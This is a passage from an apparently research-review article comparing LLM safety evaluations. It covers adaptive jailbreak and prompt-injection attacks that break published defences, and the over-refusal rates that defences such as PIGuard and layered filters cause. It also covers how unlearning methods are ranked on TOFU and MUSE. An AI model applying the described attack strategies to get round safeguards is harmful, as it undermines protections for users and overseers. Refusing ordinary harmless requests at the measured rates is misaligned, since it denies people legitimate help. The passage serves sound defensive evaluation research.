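The attacks came from four families: gradient-based search, reinforcement learning, search guided by a language model, and human attackers. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues used the same type of benchmark as the original paper and picked the attack they thought most likely to work. On HarmBench, the attack success rate (ASR) was 100% against Circuit Breakers and 98% against RPO. The attack on StruQ worked in every case tested. The ASR against MetaSecAlign was 96%, compared with a published 2%. The Data Sentinel paper had reported that almost no attacks escaped detection, but in the retest the model carried out the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as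 with no defence.

The remaining seven defences were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent uses tools such as email and a calendar. The search attack could make up to 800 queries in each of 80 scenarios. The table gives the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. "Static" means a single fixed attack template, and the last column is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed.

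| Defence | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR | Median queries to first success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

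The top row shows that some of these defences contributed little to the low static scores. Spotlighting lowers the static ASR by only two points on this model. Nasr and colleagues mention static rates as low as 1% for the prompting defences, but that figure comes from combining Spotlighting with MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. On GPT-5 Mini, the static ASR was 0% with every defence and with none, so a paper that tested only on that model could have reported a perfect score for a defence that did nothing. The adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios against the same undefended model.

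Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences add no robustness. That fits three of the four models, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the adaptive attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. With 80 scenarios, a 28-point gap is larger than sampling error, but it could still come from the attack's search, which ran once per scenario and varies a lot between runs.

Nasr and colleagues say that they did not aim to compare the 12 defences and that their numbers are "not necessarily comparable across defenses". An attack succeeds against Circuit Breakers if it produces a harmful answer, against StruQ if it produces a fixed phrase, and against PIGuard if it makes the agent take an unwanted action. The attacks also differed, so success rates of 100% against Circuit Breakers and 71% against PIGuard don't show that PIGuard is the better defence. The retest undermines the original claims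 made for the defences, but it doesn't show that any ranking was reversed, because each defence's rank among its rivals remains unknown.

Judge errors are unlikely to explain the results. Some judges produce more false positives on models trained with Circuit Breakers, but Nasr and colleagues checked all the attacks by hand.

The human attackers competed in a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that the search attack also tried, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. The budgets were unequal, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge, because the comparison is between one run of the search and everyone who attempted the scenario. Among participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75%.

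The competition's per-submission success rates are even easier to misread, because they depend on who took part and how often they submitted. They count submissions of very uneven quality, including repeated spam. With PromptGuard in front of Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded, compared with 9.3% without it, but the detector probably didn't make the model easier to attack.

### Defences that suit the test

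Testing every defence against the same fixed attack can still favour a defence built with that attack in mind. The standard example is R2D2, introduced with HarmBench in 2024, which trains a model to withstand the GCG attack. Mazeika and colleagues applied it to Zephyr 7B, an open chat model, and reported a GCG success rate of 5.9%, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for the 13B version.

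Those two baselines are different models with different safety training, so R2D2 alone doesn't account for the gap of about 25 points. In a fairer comparison, between Zephyr with and without R2D2, the defence helped against every attack, though much less against some than others. Beyer and colleagues attribute this pattern to the opening phrases that GCG tries to make the model produce. R2D2 trains the model to resist attacks that aim for such phrases, and the model also holds up relatively well against AutoDAN, which aims for them too. It remains vulnerable to PAIR, which relies much less on a fixed phrase. Mazeika and colleagues themselves suggested training against several kinds of attack.

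A defence can be specific to one attack even if it wasn't trained against that attack. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards on Vicuna 7B with 100 JailbreakBench requests. Under a genetic search similar to AutoDAN, the ASR was 74% with no safeguard and 3% with a guard model, a separate classifier that screens prompts and responses. Five of the other six made no clear difference. When a language model rewrote the prompts instead, as in PAIR, the ASR against the guard model was 19%, although this attack had about a thirtieth of the search budget.

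Even a test described as adaptive can underestimate how vulnerable a defence is. JBShield detects jailbreaks by looking for two patterns in a model's internal activity, one associated with harmful content and one with jailbreaks. Its original evaluation included a version of GCG modified to work against the detector, and reported an attack success rate of 0% on Llama 3 8B. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, could not repeat that test because the original paper gave few details of the modified attack and no code was public. They developed their own attack, which succeeded 53.4% of the time on the same model.

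The researchers' first attack on JBShield had an attack success rate (ASR) between 1.0% and 6.1% across five configurations. If they had stopped there, they could have reported that JBShield mostly withstood the attack. Their final attack averaged 46.2% over five configurations. With JBShield's second component, which tries to steer the model back towards a safe answer, the highest ASR in those configurations was 30.7%.

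The 53.4% ASR covers only the 88 requests, out of 100, for which the optimisation produced a candidate prompt. The attack worked on 47 of the full 100, which still contradicts the claim of 0%. When Derya and Sunar recalibrated JBShield's detector with more examples, the ASR rose to 64.1% of 92 prompts, or 59 of the 100 requests.

Derya and Sunar also propose a replacement, RTV, and report an ASR of only 7% for the best adaptive attack on it. This is weaker evidence for RTV than the 53.4% is against JBShield, because they designed both RTV and the attack. They made a serious effort, since the attack took about 13 times as many steps as the one on JBShield, but they have more reason to look for further weaknesses in a rival's defence than in their own.

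The ranking also depends on the attack. JBShield detects more PAIR prompts than RTV (77% against 58%) and more AutoDAN prompts (97% against 72%), but RTV does better on five of the nine standard attacks. JBShield had 30 examples of each type of attack to learn from and RTV had none, so even these scores don't compare the two detectors with the same information.

### Comparisons under equal conditions

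*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tested several defences with the same models, requests, judge and limit on attempts. One, the self-reminder, adds a note after the user's message telling the model to decline harmful requests. Another, spotlighting, marks the message as data instead of instructions. The layered defence uses both, then has the model reread its answer in a fresh context and replaces it with a refusal if the model finds it harmful.

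Each defence first faced one fixed prompt for each of 300 HarmBench requests. It then faced a language model that could write up to ten prompts per request and read each reply before writing the next prompt.

| Defence | Qwen2.5 7B, fixed prompt | Qwen2.5 7B, ten attempts | Llama 3.1 8B, fixed prompt | Llama 3.1 8B, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
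| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

On Qwen, the defences rank in the same order in both tests, although the gap between Spotlighting and the self-reminder is within sampling error in the ten-attempt test. On Llama, Spotlighting leads the self-reminder by one point on fixed prompts, which is practically a tie, but with ten attempts it lets through almost twice as many attacks. Bayoumi and colleagues describe this as static tests putting the defences in the wrong order, which is too strong for a near-tie, although anyone who chose Spotlighting for its one-point lead would have picked the weaker defence.

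Bayoumi and colleagues also say that static tests report roughly three times more protection than these defences provide against ten attempts. Their numbers support a milder conclusion, because ten attempts also raise the ASR of the undefended model. On Qwen, the layered defence lowers the ASR by 24.3 points in the static test and by 29.3 points in the adaptive one, but the share of otherwise successful attacks that it blocks falls from 71% to 39%. On Llama, that share falls only from 82% to 75%, and the self-reminder's share rises slightly, from 63% to 66%. Comparing a defence's adaptive score with its own static score mixes the weakness of the defence with the strength of the attack, so researchers also need to test the undefended model against the stronger attack.

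Most of the increase in attack success rate on Qwen came from the extra attempts rather than from adapting to the replies. In a smaller test on 100 requests, an attacker that never saw the replies beat the layered defence on 41 requests, compared with 48 for one that did and 11 for the fixed prompts. With no defence, the figures were 70, 72 and 33 respectively. Much of the apparent gap between static and adaptive tests can therefore be the difference between one attempt and ten. The attacker was a fairly weak 7B model, so a stronger one might benefit more from seeing the replies.

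A different choice of requests could have hidden these results. Bayoumi and colleagues first tried AdvBench and JailbreakBench, where attacks on the undefended models succeeded only 0.7% and 2.2% of the time. Any defence tested on those benchmarks would have had an attack success rate close to zero.

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) makes a broader comparison, testing 19 attacks and 15 defences. It sets one query budget for each type of attack, from five queries per request for simple templates to 80 for attacks that use a language model, so an attack with several variants gets fewer tries with each. Plain harmful requests get the same budget as the attacks, which provides the repetition baseline missing from most papers. On GPT-4o, making the plain request five times succeeded at least once for 7% of the harmful goals, while three well-known role-play templates never succeeded.

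Luo and Han then ran five of the more effective attacks against each defence on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. The guard model WildGuard, screening prompts, cut the ASR by 80% on average. PromptGuard cut it by 54%, a filter for unnatural text by 19% and RPO by 2%. RPO's result shows that some defences fail even against attacks that weren't designed to beat them. No defence was best on every measure, but combinations did well. Luo and Han recommend three of them. The most protective, which uses two input detectors, a self-reminder and three output detectors, cut the ASR by 97%.

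That 97% is not a worst-case figure, because Luo and Han selected the five attacks for their success on undefended models. They acknowledge that this may miss attacks aimed at a particular defence, but reasoned that picking attacks separately for each defence would look like cherry-picking and that testing every pair would take too many resources. CASCADE gives good evidence of which defences stop existing attacks, but it doesn't show how well any defence would hold up against an attacker trying to break that defence specifically.

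Nor can anyone calculate a combination's protection from the scores of its parts. If two defences judge the same prompt and let attacks through with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, both fail with probability

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures. Two defences that each let through 20% of attacks would together let through 4% if their failures were independent, but 13.6% if the correlation were 0.6. Even this formula leaves out an attacker who writes new prompts for the combined system, and defences that alter the prompt before the next one sees it. In the tests by Alotaibi and Ahmed, estimates built from separately measured safeguards were too low in every comparison precise enough to tell. The same method predicted that the full set of seven would refuse 60% of harmless prompts, and the measured figure was 83%.

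### The price in refused requests

A system with an over-refusal rate of 83% is useless for most purposes, however few attacks succeed. Alotaibi and Ahmed had set each adjustable detector to block only 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions, but the harmless test prompts were different from those instructions, and the same thresholds blocked far more of them. Over-refusal rates are as hard to compare between papers as ASRs, because one paper may use everyday questions while another uses questions written to sound dangerous.

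Beyer and colleagues note that many defence papers report scores on general ability tests but none for over-refusal. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) likewise found that original defence papers and later benchmarks usually cover only some of the side effects of defences, which include over-refusal, worse performance and extra computation. In the AgentDojo results, PIGuard had the lowest adaptive ASR on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

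Bayoumi and colleagues measured over-refusal on XSTest, which includes 250 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. They then divided each defence's reduction in ASR by its increase in false refusals:

$$\text{exchange rate}=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{none}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{defence}}}{\mathrm{FR}_{\text{defence}}-\mathrm{FR}_{\text{none}}}$$

where FR is the share of safe prompts that the model refuses. They report this rate for Qwen with ten attempts. The same calculation for Llama uses their published scores.

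| Defence | False refusals, Qwen | ASR points gained per point of false refusal, Qwen | False refusals, Llama | ASR points gained per point of false refusal, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | | 8.0% | |
| Self-reminder | 10.8% | 11.7 | 22.8% | 2.1 |
| Spotlighting | 12.4% | 6.3 | 13.6% | 2.9 |
| Layered | 19.6% | 2.9 | 25.6% | 2.0 |

The order of the defences on Qwen is weak evidence for their order on other models. On Qwen, the self-reminder appears to give the most protection per additional refusal, and each stronger defence gives less. The self-reminder's rate of 11.7 depends on only three additional refusals among 250 prompts. With two it would have been 17.5, and with four 8.8. On Llama, the self-reminder caused 37 additional refusals and its rate was 2.1, behind Spotlighting.

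The rate is also an average over the whole change from no defence. For a developer who already uses Spotlighting on Qwen, the layered defence would add 11.7 points of protection and 7.2 points of false refusals. That is 1.6 points of protection per added point of false refusals, compared with the average of 2.9.

Rereading the answer without changing the prompt might keep much of the layered defence's protection and avoid most of its false refusals, but Bayoumi and colleagues didn't test that version. On Qwen, the reread provided most of the layered defence's advantage over Spotlighting in the static test but caused only 16 of its 49 false refusals. On Llama, the reread caused four of 64 false refusals.

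Whether a rate is good depends on who uses the system. If one request in 1,000 were harmful and the layered defence's results on Qwen held for real traffic, then out of 100,000 requests the defence would prevent about 29 harmful answers and refuse about 10,000 more harmless requests. XSTest prompts are much more likely to trigger a refusal than ordinary ones, so the real number of extra refusals would be far lower. But a ratio that gives equal weight to a percentage point of harmful answers prevented and a percentage point of harmless requests refused doesn't show how many people each one affects.

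### Attackers with limited budgets

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power and ask whether that attacker can break a defence, whatever the expense. They don't count a defence as secure if a cluster of graphics cards can defeat it in a day. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, object that real attackers have finite budgets and choose attacks that are worth the expense. A defender could then succeed by making attacks too expensive, even if every attack would eventually work.

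This is a reasonable standard for a company that runs its own model and can limit queries or close suspicious accounts, especially when a single harmful answer does little damage. Nasr and colleagues themselves consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. The objection also applies to the JBShield retest, which gave the attacker the model's weights and full knowledge of the detector, neither of which an outside user of a hosted model has.

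Most of the original claims were still misleading, even for ordinary attackers, because neither attack needed anything close to unlimited computing power. Against the defences on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took between 14 and 46 queries. Bayoumi and colleagues allowed ten attempts per request, which took about four minutes on one consumer graphics card. On these budgets, ASRs that had been near zero rose to 45% or 90%.

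If a defence aims to make jailbreaking take more effort, its evaluation should measure that effort. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average effort per request by the attack success rate (ASR) to get the effort per successful jailbreak, then divides the result by the same figure for the undefended model. For example, if an attacker averages four attempts per request and succeeds on 80% of requests, each success takes five attempts. If a defence raises the average to eight attempts and lowers the ASR to 40%, each success takes 20 attempts, or four times as many. The ratio still depends on the attack and on when the attacker gives up, so two defences' ratios are comparable only if both were tested with the same attack and the same limit on effort.

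The choice of attack can reverse the conclusion. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3 4B with a version that had additional safety training, using 200 HarmBench requests and up to ten steps per attack. After the additional training, PAIR's attack success rate fell from 98% to 75%, but GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. Simple jailbreak templates succeeded on 86% of requests before the training and 83% after it.

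Those templates also required the least computation of the three attacks on both models. To succeed on half of the requests, they needed an average of 21.2 trillion arithmetic operations per request on the original model and 24.5 trillion on the safety-trained one. For an attacker who picks the attack requiring the least computation, the additional training increased the computation needed by about 16%.

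## Unlearning methods compared on TOFU and MUSE

Unlearning has a problem similar to over-refusal, because a method can forget more by damaging the model more. The ranking of methods on TOFU and MUSE therefore depends heavily on how researchers account for that damage.

### Four loss functions

Let $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and let $\theta_0$ be the weights before unlearning. Ordinary training lowers the loss $\ell_\theta=-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$. Gradient ascent raises it on the forget set $F$, by minimising

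$$L_{\text{GA}}=-\mathbb{E}_{F}\,[\ell_\theta]$$

This quantity has no lower limit, so training keeps changing the model long after it has stopped giving the answer. Gradient difference adds the ordinary loss on the retain set $R$, with a weight $\lambda$ that sets how much retention counts:

$$L_{\text{GD}}=-\mathbb{E}_{F}\,[\ell_\theta]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\,[\ell_\theta]$$

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) compares the answer's current probability with its original one:

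$$L_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)\right]+\lambda\,(\text{retain term}),\qquad r=\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}$$

Each forget example then changes the weights as in gradient ascent, but with its gradient multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. This factor starts at 1. With $\beta=0.5$, it drops to 0.18 once the answer is 100 times less likely than at the start, and to 0.02 once it is 10,000 times less likely. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, tracked the factor during training on TOFU and found that it fell to nearly zero soon after the first of five passes through the data. NPO therefore in effect stops training early, which limits the damage to the model but can leave the forgetting incomplete.

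SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model. It uses the answer's probability adjusted for its length $|y|$, and a constant $\delta$:

$$L_{\text{SimNPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log\left(1+e^{\delta}\,p_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta/|y|}\right)\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\,[\ell_\theta]$$

The retain term in the NPO formula varies between implementations. The OpenUnlearning software of Dorna and colleagues uses the ordinary loss there, while Wang and colleagues use a KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions on the retain set have moved from the original model's. Two papers can therefore both report "NPO with $\lambda=1$" after training on different objectives. Dorna and colleagues also found that RMU had been implemented only for WMDP, and UNDIAL for none of the three main benchmarks. They put nine methods, 16 metrics and the three benchmarks into one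 framework so that researchers could at least run the same code.

### How damage passes for forgetting

All four methods forget more with a higher learning rate or longer training, and the three with a retain term also forget more with a lower $\lambda$. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case of forgetting in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*. They used gradient ascent to remove 10% of TOFU from Llama 2 7B and scored the answers by ROUGE-L recall, roughly the share of the reference answer that reappears in the model's answer in the same order. The score fell from 0.91 to 0.00 on the forget set and from 0.90 to 0.00 on the retain set. In the paper's example of a collapsed model, the model answers a question about an invented novelist with "keen keen keen".

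The target score on the forget set should be above zero. A model retrained without that set scored 0.38 on it, since a wrong answer can share much of its wording with the right one. Some metrics also rank the model ruined by gradient ascent above the retrained one. Lu and colleagues count a higher truth ratio as better, and gradient ascent scored 0.74 on it, compared with 0.67 for the retrained model.

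Suppose two methods start from a model that scores 80% on both the retain set and the forget set, and that researchers can adjust each method's strength after training.

| Invented example | Retain-set score | Forget-set score |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 80% | 80% |
| Method A, as trained | 40% | 5% |
| Method B, as trained | 72% | 25% |
| Method A, weakened to match B | 72% | 50% |
| Method B, strengthened to match A | 40% | 10% |

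On forgetting alone, method A scores 20 points higher than method B. If both must keep a retain-set score of 72%, B leads by 25 points. If 40% is acceptable, A leads by five. Comparing the methods at the same retain-set score makes the comparison fair, but someone still has to choose that score. The comparison at 72% is more useful because few people would use a model that has lost half of its ability.

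### Calibrated comparisons

Wang and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure. After unlearning, they blend the new weights with the old ones,

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta$$

and search for the largest $\alpha$ at which the blended model keeps a fixed share of its original retain-set score. The share was 95% for Phi-1.5, a small model, and 90% for Llama 2 7B. Then they compare only what is left of the forget set. Tuning $\lambda$ could in principle serve the same purpose, but the scores jumped around as it changed, and every new value meant another training run.

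Both scores are extraction strengths. If the model needs the first $k$ tokens of an answer before it can complete the rest word for word, the extraction strength is $1-k/|y|$, where $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens. A model that needs the first five tokens of a 20-token answer scores 0.75. Wang and colleagues chose this metric from five candidates because, overall, its score before an attack on the unlearned model best predicted its score after the attack.

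These results are for Llama 2 7B when the forget set is 10% of TOFU. The KL method is gradient ascent with a KL retain term, and RMU scrambles the model's internal representation of the forget set.

| Method | Retain set, uncalibrated | Forget set, uncalibrated | Retain set, calibrated | Forget set, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.83 | 0.83 | | |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
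| RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| KL | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Gradient difference | not reported | not reported | 0.78 | 0.10 |

Before calibration, gradient ascent and RMU achieve perfect forgetting and NPO achieves the least. After calibration, NPO outperforms both. But when only 1% of TOFU is to be forgotten, gradient ascent still outperforms NPO after calibration (0.13 against 0.25; lower is better).

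The calibration is looser than the procedure suggests. A 90% threshold should leave every method with at least 0.745 on the retain set, but the published scores for Llama range from 0.70 to 0.79. This may be because the pseudocode returns the last $\alpha$ tested, even if it failed the threshold. The reversal still holds, because gradient ascent retained less than NPO and still forgot less, but small differences in the last column aren't very meaningful.

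### Gradient difference against NPO

More surprisingly, gradient difference, the older baseline, beat NPO on Llama in two of the three settings. Wang and colleagues tuned both methods and chose a retain weight of 2 for gradient difference and 20 for NPO. Their tuning results also show how the methods performed with other weights. The table gives calibrated forget-set scores on Llama 2 7B.

| Retain weight $\lambda$ for both | 1% forgotten: GD / NPO | 5% forgotten: GD / NPO | 10% forgotten: GD / NPO |
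|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 / 0.31 | 0.44 / 0.61 | 0.29 / 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.35 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.11 | 0.29 / 0.37 |
| 50 | 0.57 / 0.14 | 0.70 / 0.04 | 0.73 / 0.34 |

Gradient difference (GD) beats NPO in every setting when both use a retain weight $\lambda$ of 1, the value NPO's developers suggested, but loses in every setting when both use 50. A researcher could therefore give both methods the same weight, call the comparison controlled and get either result, depending on the weight. The two retain terms are different quantities, so the same $\lambda$ doesn't affect both methods equally, and each method needs its own search. With the best weight for each method in each setting, GD wins at 1% and 10% and NPO wins at 5%.

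Wang and colleagues conclude that methods based on gradient ascent remain promising and that NPO is less attractive than previously believed. The first claim is well supported, but the second holds mainly for Llama and for TOFU's original wording. On paraphrased versions of the data, the 10% result changes from 0.10 against 0.37 to 0.120 against 0.124, practically a tie, and NPO is slightly ahead in the other two settings. On Phi-1.5 with the original wording, NPO beats gradient difference in all three settings. One score per setting, without error bars, is too little evidence to name a winner.

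Details that aren't specific to any method can matter as much. Stopping the KL method's training early cut its forget-set score in the 5% setting from 0.095 to 0.023, and the model also retained more. If a new method included early stopping and its baseline didn't, the new method would get credit for the gain from early stopping.

### A test of the metrics

Extraction strength also came out best in a test designed by Dorna and colleagues. They trained 60 versions of Llama 3.2 1B. Half were trained on the facts in a TOFU forget set, with some facts paraphrased or rewritten as biographies, and half on similar text without those facts. A metric's faithfulness is the probability that it gives a random model trained on the facts a higher score than a random model trained without them.

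Another test used about 400 unlearned models, excluding any that had lost more than 20% of their utility. The models were either briefly retrained on the forget set or had their weights compressed to four bits. A metric does badly if its score first indicates that a model has forgotten the facts, but then recovers suspiciously fast.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Stable under retraining | Stable under compression | Overall |
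|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference (Min-K) | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.67 |

MUSE bases its privacy score on membership inference, which is an attempt to tell whether a text was in the training data. The table suggests that compressing the model can by itself change such a score. Both this test and the one by Wang and colleagues used TOFU, so their agreement on extraction strength may not extend to news articles or books.

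TOFU's main metric, the truth ratio, is the most faithful of the five but the least stable under retraining. Papers also use the name for more than one formula. In the version given earlier, a small value means the model still favours the truth. Dorna and colleagues divide the probability of the correct answer by the sum of the probabilities of the correct and wrong answers, so in their version a large value means the same thing. Anyone copying a truth ratio from one paper into another's table could therefore misread which direction is better.

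### One set of models, two rankings

Dorna and colleagues then compared eight methods on TOFU. They allotted 27 tuning runs to each, although the settings they list for gradient difference add up to only 20. The combined score is a harmonic mean, so one very low component can pull it almost to zero. Its forgetting component combines four metrics, including extraction strength. Its privacy component measures how closely the model resembles a retrained one under membership inference. An appendix ranks the methods again without the privacy component.

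| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Combined, with privacy | Combined, without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 (1st) | 0.49 (6th) |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 (2nd) | 0.53 (5th) |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 (tied 4th) | 0.69 (4th) |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 (8th) | 0.87 (1st) |

Gradient difference goes from last to first, and SimNPO from first to sixth, although the models and their component scores are the same. The ranking with privacy is better if the aim is a model that behaves as if it had never seen the data. The retrained model scores only 0.31 on forgetting, so without privacy a method gains by forgetting more than the retrained model does. The formula without privacy would give the retrained model about 0.47, behind six of the eight methods. The appendix prints 0.58, which is its score with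 privacy. Someone who only wants certain text never to appear again may not mind the extra forgetting, but would still have to accept the loss of utility.

Gradient difference ranked last partly because of how the methods were tuned. Privacy scores require a retrained model, which a developer wouldn't normally have, so Dorna and colleagues selected settings by forgetting and utility alone. This favours settings that forget aggressively, which the final score penalises. Gradient difference might have ranked higher with other settings.

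### What different amounts of tuning support

Papers that propose new methods vary widely in how much they tune their baselines. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, ran OpenUnlearning's fine-tuning baselines with the default settings. Their own method, CURE, leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a module that checks each answer against a stored list of facts to withhold, then rewrites the answer if it finds a leak. GPT-4o judged whether answers leaked TOFU facts, both on direct questions and on indirect ones that don't name the author.

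| Llama 3.1 8B | Leaks, direct questions | Leaks, indirect questions | Retain-set ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.25% | 15.60% | 0.995 |
| Gradient difference | 0.00% | 2.05% | 0.540 |
| NPO | 8.50% | 3.15% | 0.486 |
| RMU | 4.00% | 14.55% | 0.991 |
| CURE | 2.25% | 4.80% | 0.995 |

Kim and colleagues measured every method on the same model, questions and judge, so they can claim that CURE offers a better balance than gradient difference and NPO at the software's default settings. But they didn't look for settings that preserve more of the retain-set score, so they can't claim that those two methods have to lose half of it. They used the same judging procedure to label CURE's TOFU training examples, which gave CURE, but not the baselines, a chance to learn what that judge counts as a leak. CURE also does a different job, since the facts remain in the weights and anyone who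 has the weights can run the model without the module.

Lu and colleagues tested their baselines more thoroughly, trying four learning rates and running everything with three random seeds. Their method, DareU, uses reinforcement learning to train the model to give answers that a classifier can't trace to the forget set. On a combined measure of closeness to a retrained model, DareU scored 0.82 on Llama 2 7B, where the runner-up, gradient difference, scored 0.61. On Qwen3 8B it scored 0.80, and the runner-up, SCRUB, scored 0.73. The learning-rate search makes this stronger evidence than a comparison at default settings, because a badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain the lead. A search over learning rates alone wouldn't rule out a badly chosen retain weight, the setting that reversed the ranking of gradient difference and NPO when Wang and colleagues tuned it.

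Fixed settings raise the same doubt. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) fixes two hyperparameters at 1 to make the search easier, which is fair only if 1 suits every method in the table about equally well. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) compares eleven methods in OpenUnlearning and gives most of them the same learning rate, $10^{-5}$, along with some method-specific settings. That rate is the lowest that Dorna and colleagues tried for any of their eight methods. Such a comparison shows how the methods perform under one training recipe, and some may need a higher rate.

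*UnlearningSoup* (2026) gives every existing method the same seven rounds of tuning on TOFU, then carries the best configuration over to MUSE and WMDP with five more rounds. Its results can support a claim about which method is best after a fixed amount of tuning, which is what a developer with limited time wants to know. A method that needs 27 runs to work well would look worse in this comparison than in OpenUnlearning's ranking.

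Equal tuning doesn't make results comparable if the starting models differ. MUSE's published models were trained on raw text, so *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* follows Dorna and colleagues and first trains them on question-answer pairs. *BLADE* (2026) uses the models as MUSE provides them. Both papers test Llama 2 7B on MUSE's news articles, but readers can't compare their results.

*BLADE* runs five random seeds and reports the spread, which makes it easier to tell a lead from noise. Its combined score for TOFU is the harmonic mean of utility and two measures of how far the old answers have disappeared, without a measure of privacy. This is close to the ranking that put gradient difference first, so a high score could come from overshooting. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) reports OpenUnlearning's combined score with and without privacy, so readers can see whether its claim depends on including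 privacy.

### Do TOFU and MUSE measure forgetting?

Better tuning helps little if the benchmarks are poor. Thaker and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that unlearning benchmarks are weak measures of progress. Dorna and colleagues cite that paper when discussing the limitations of their own work. They concede that the set-ups may not reflect how models really learn and unlearn, and that even the division into a forget set and a retain set needs scrutiny.

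The RMU row in the table of leaks is good evidence for the critics. RMU cut leaks on direct questions from 98% to 4% with hardly any loss on the retain set, but cut leaks on indirect questions only from 15.6% to 14.6%. TOFU's original evaluation reuses the training questions, so it would have missed most of this difference. The indirect test leaves little room for improvement, though, since even the original model leaked on fewer than one question in six.

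TOFU's privacy tests have a different flaw. Lu and colleagues ran a membership inference attack on their retrained model, which had never seen the forget set. The attack scored 0.997, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score must reflect some difference between the forget set and the comparison texts that is unrelated to training. Dorna and colleagues generated new comparison data with TOFU's original prompts to get a closer match.

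One reply to the critics is to build better metrics. In *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning*, Miao, Hu and colleagues (2025) identify the core tokens of an answer, use a validation set to correct for bias in the model's confidence in them, and apply a statistical test to the result. They report that this method overcomes the limits of existing metrics.

Another reply is to judge the answers a model writes. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) does this for 12 methods on WMDP. On multiple-choice questions, models trained with NPO kept about as much general ability as those trained with methods like RMU, but they did much worse when they had to write their own answers. Two classifiers of different sizes and GPT-4o-mini judged written answers about the removed knowledge, and they agreed on the broad pattern across methods. The pattern is therefore unlikely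 to come from one judge's quirks, although all three could share a mistake.

A new metric can also add to the confusion by giving authors one more ranking to choose from. Dorna and colleagues have published more than 450 models, including some with known training data, so anyone who proposes a metric can check whether it identifies the models that were not trained on the facts.

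## Removing dangerous knowledge from open-weight models

TOFU's facts are fictitious, so a model that fails to forget them harms nobody. Other unlearning work targets real knowledge about biological, chemical and cyber weapons, often in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and change. Developers have claimed that such methods remove the knowledge and that fine-tuning (further training on a fairly small dataset) won't bring it back.

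Testing whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge is different from testing whether it resists learning that knowledge through fine-tuning. A model can lack the knowledge and still learn it from a textbook, and resistance to fine-tuning may have some other cause even when the model still holds the knowledge.

### Is the knowledge gone?

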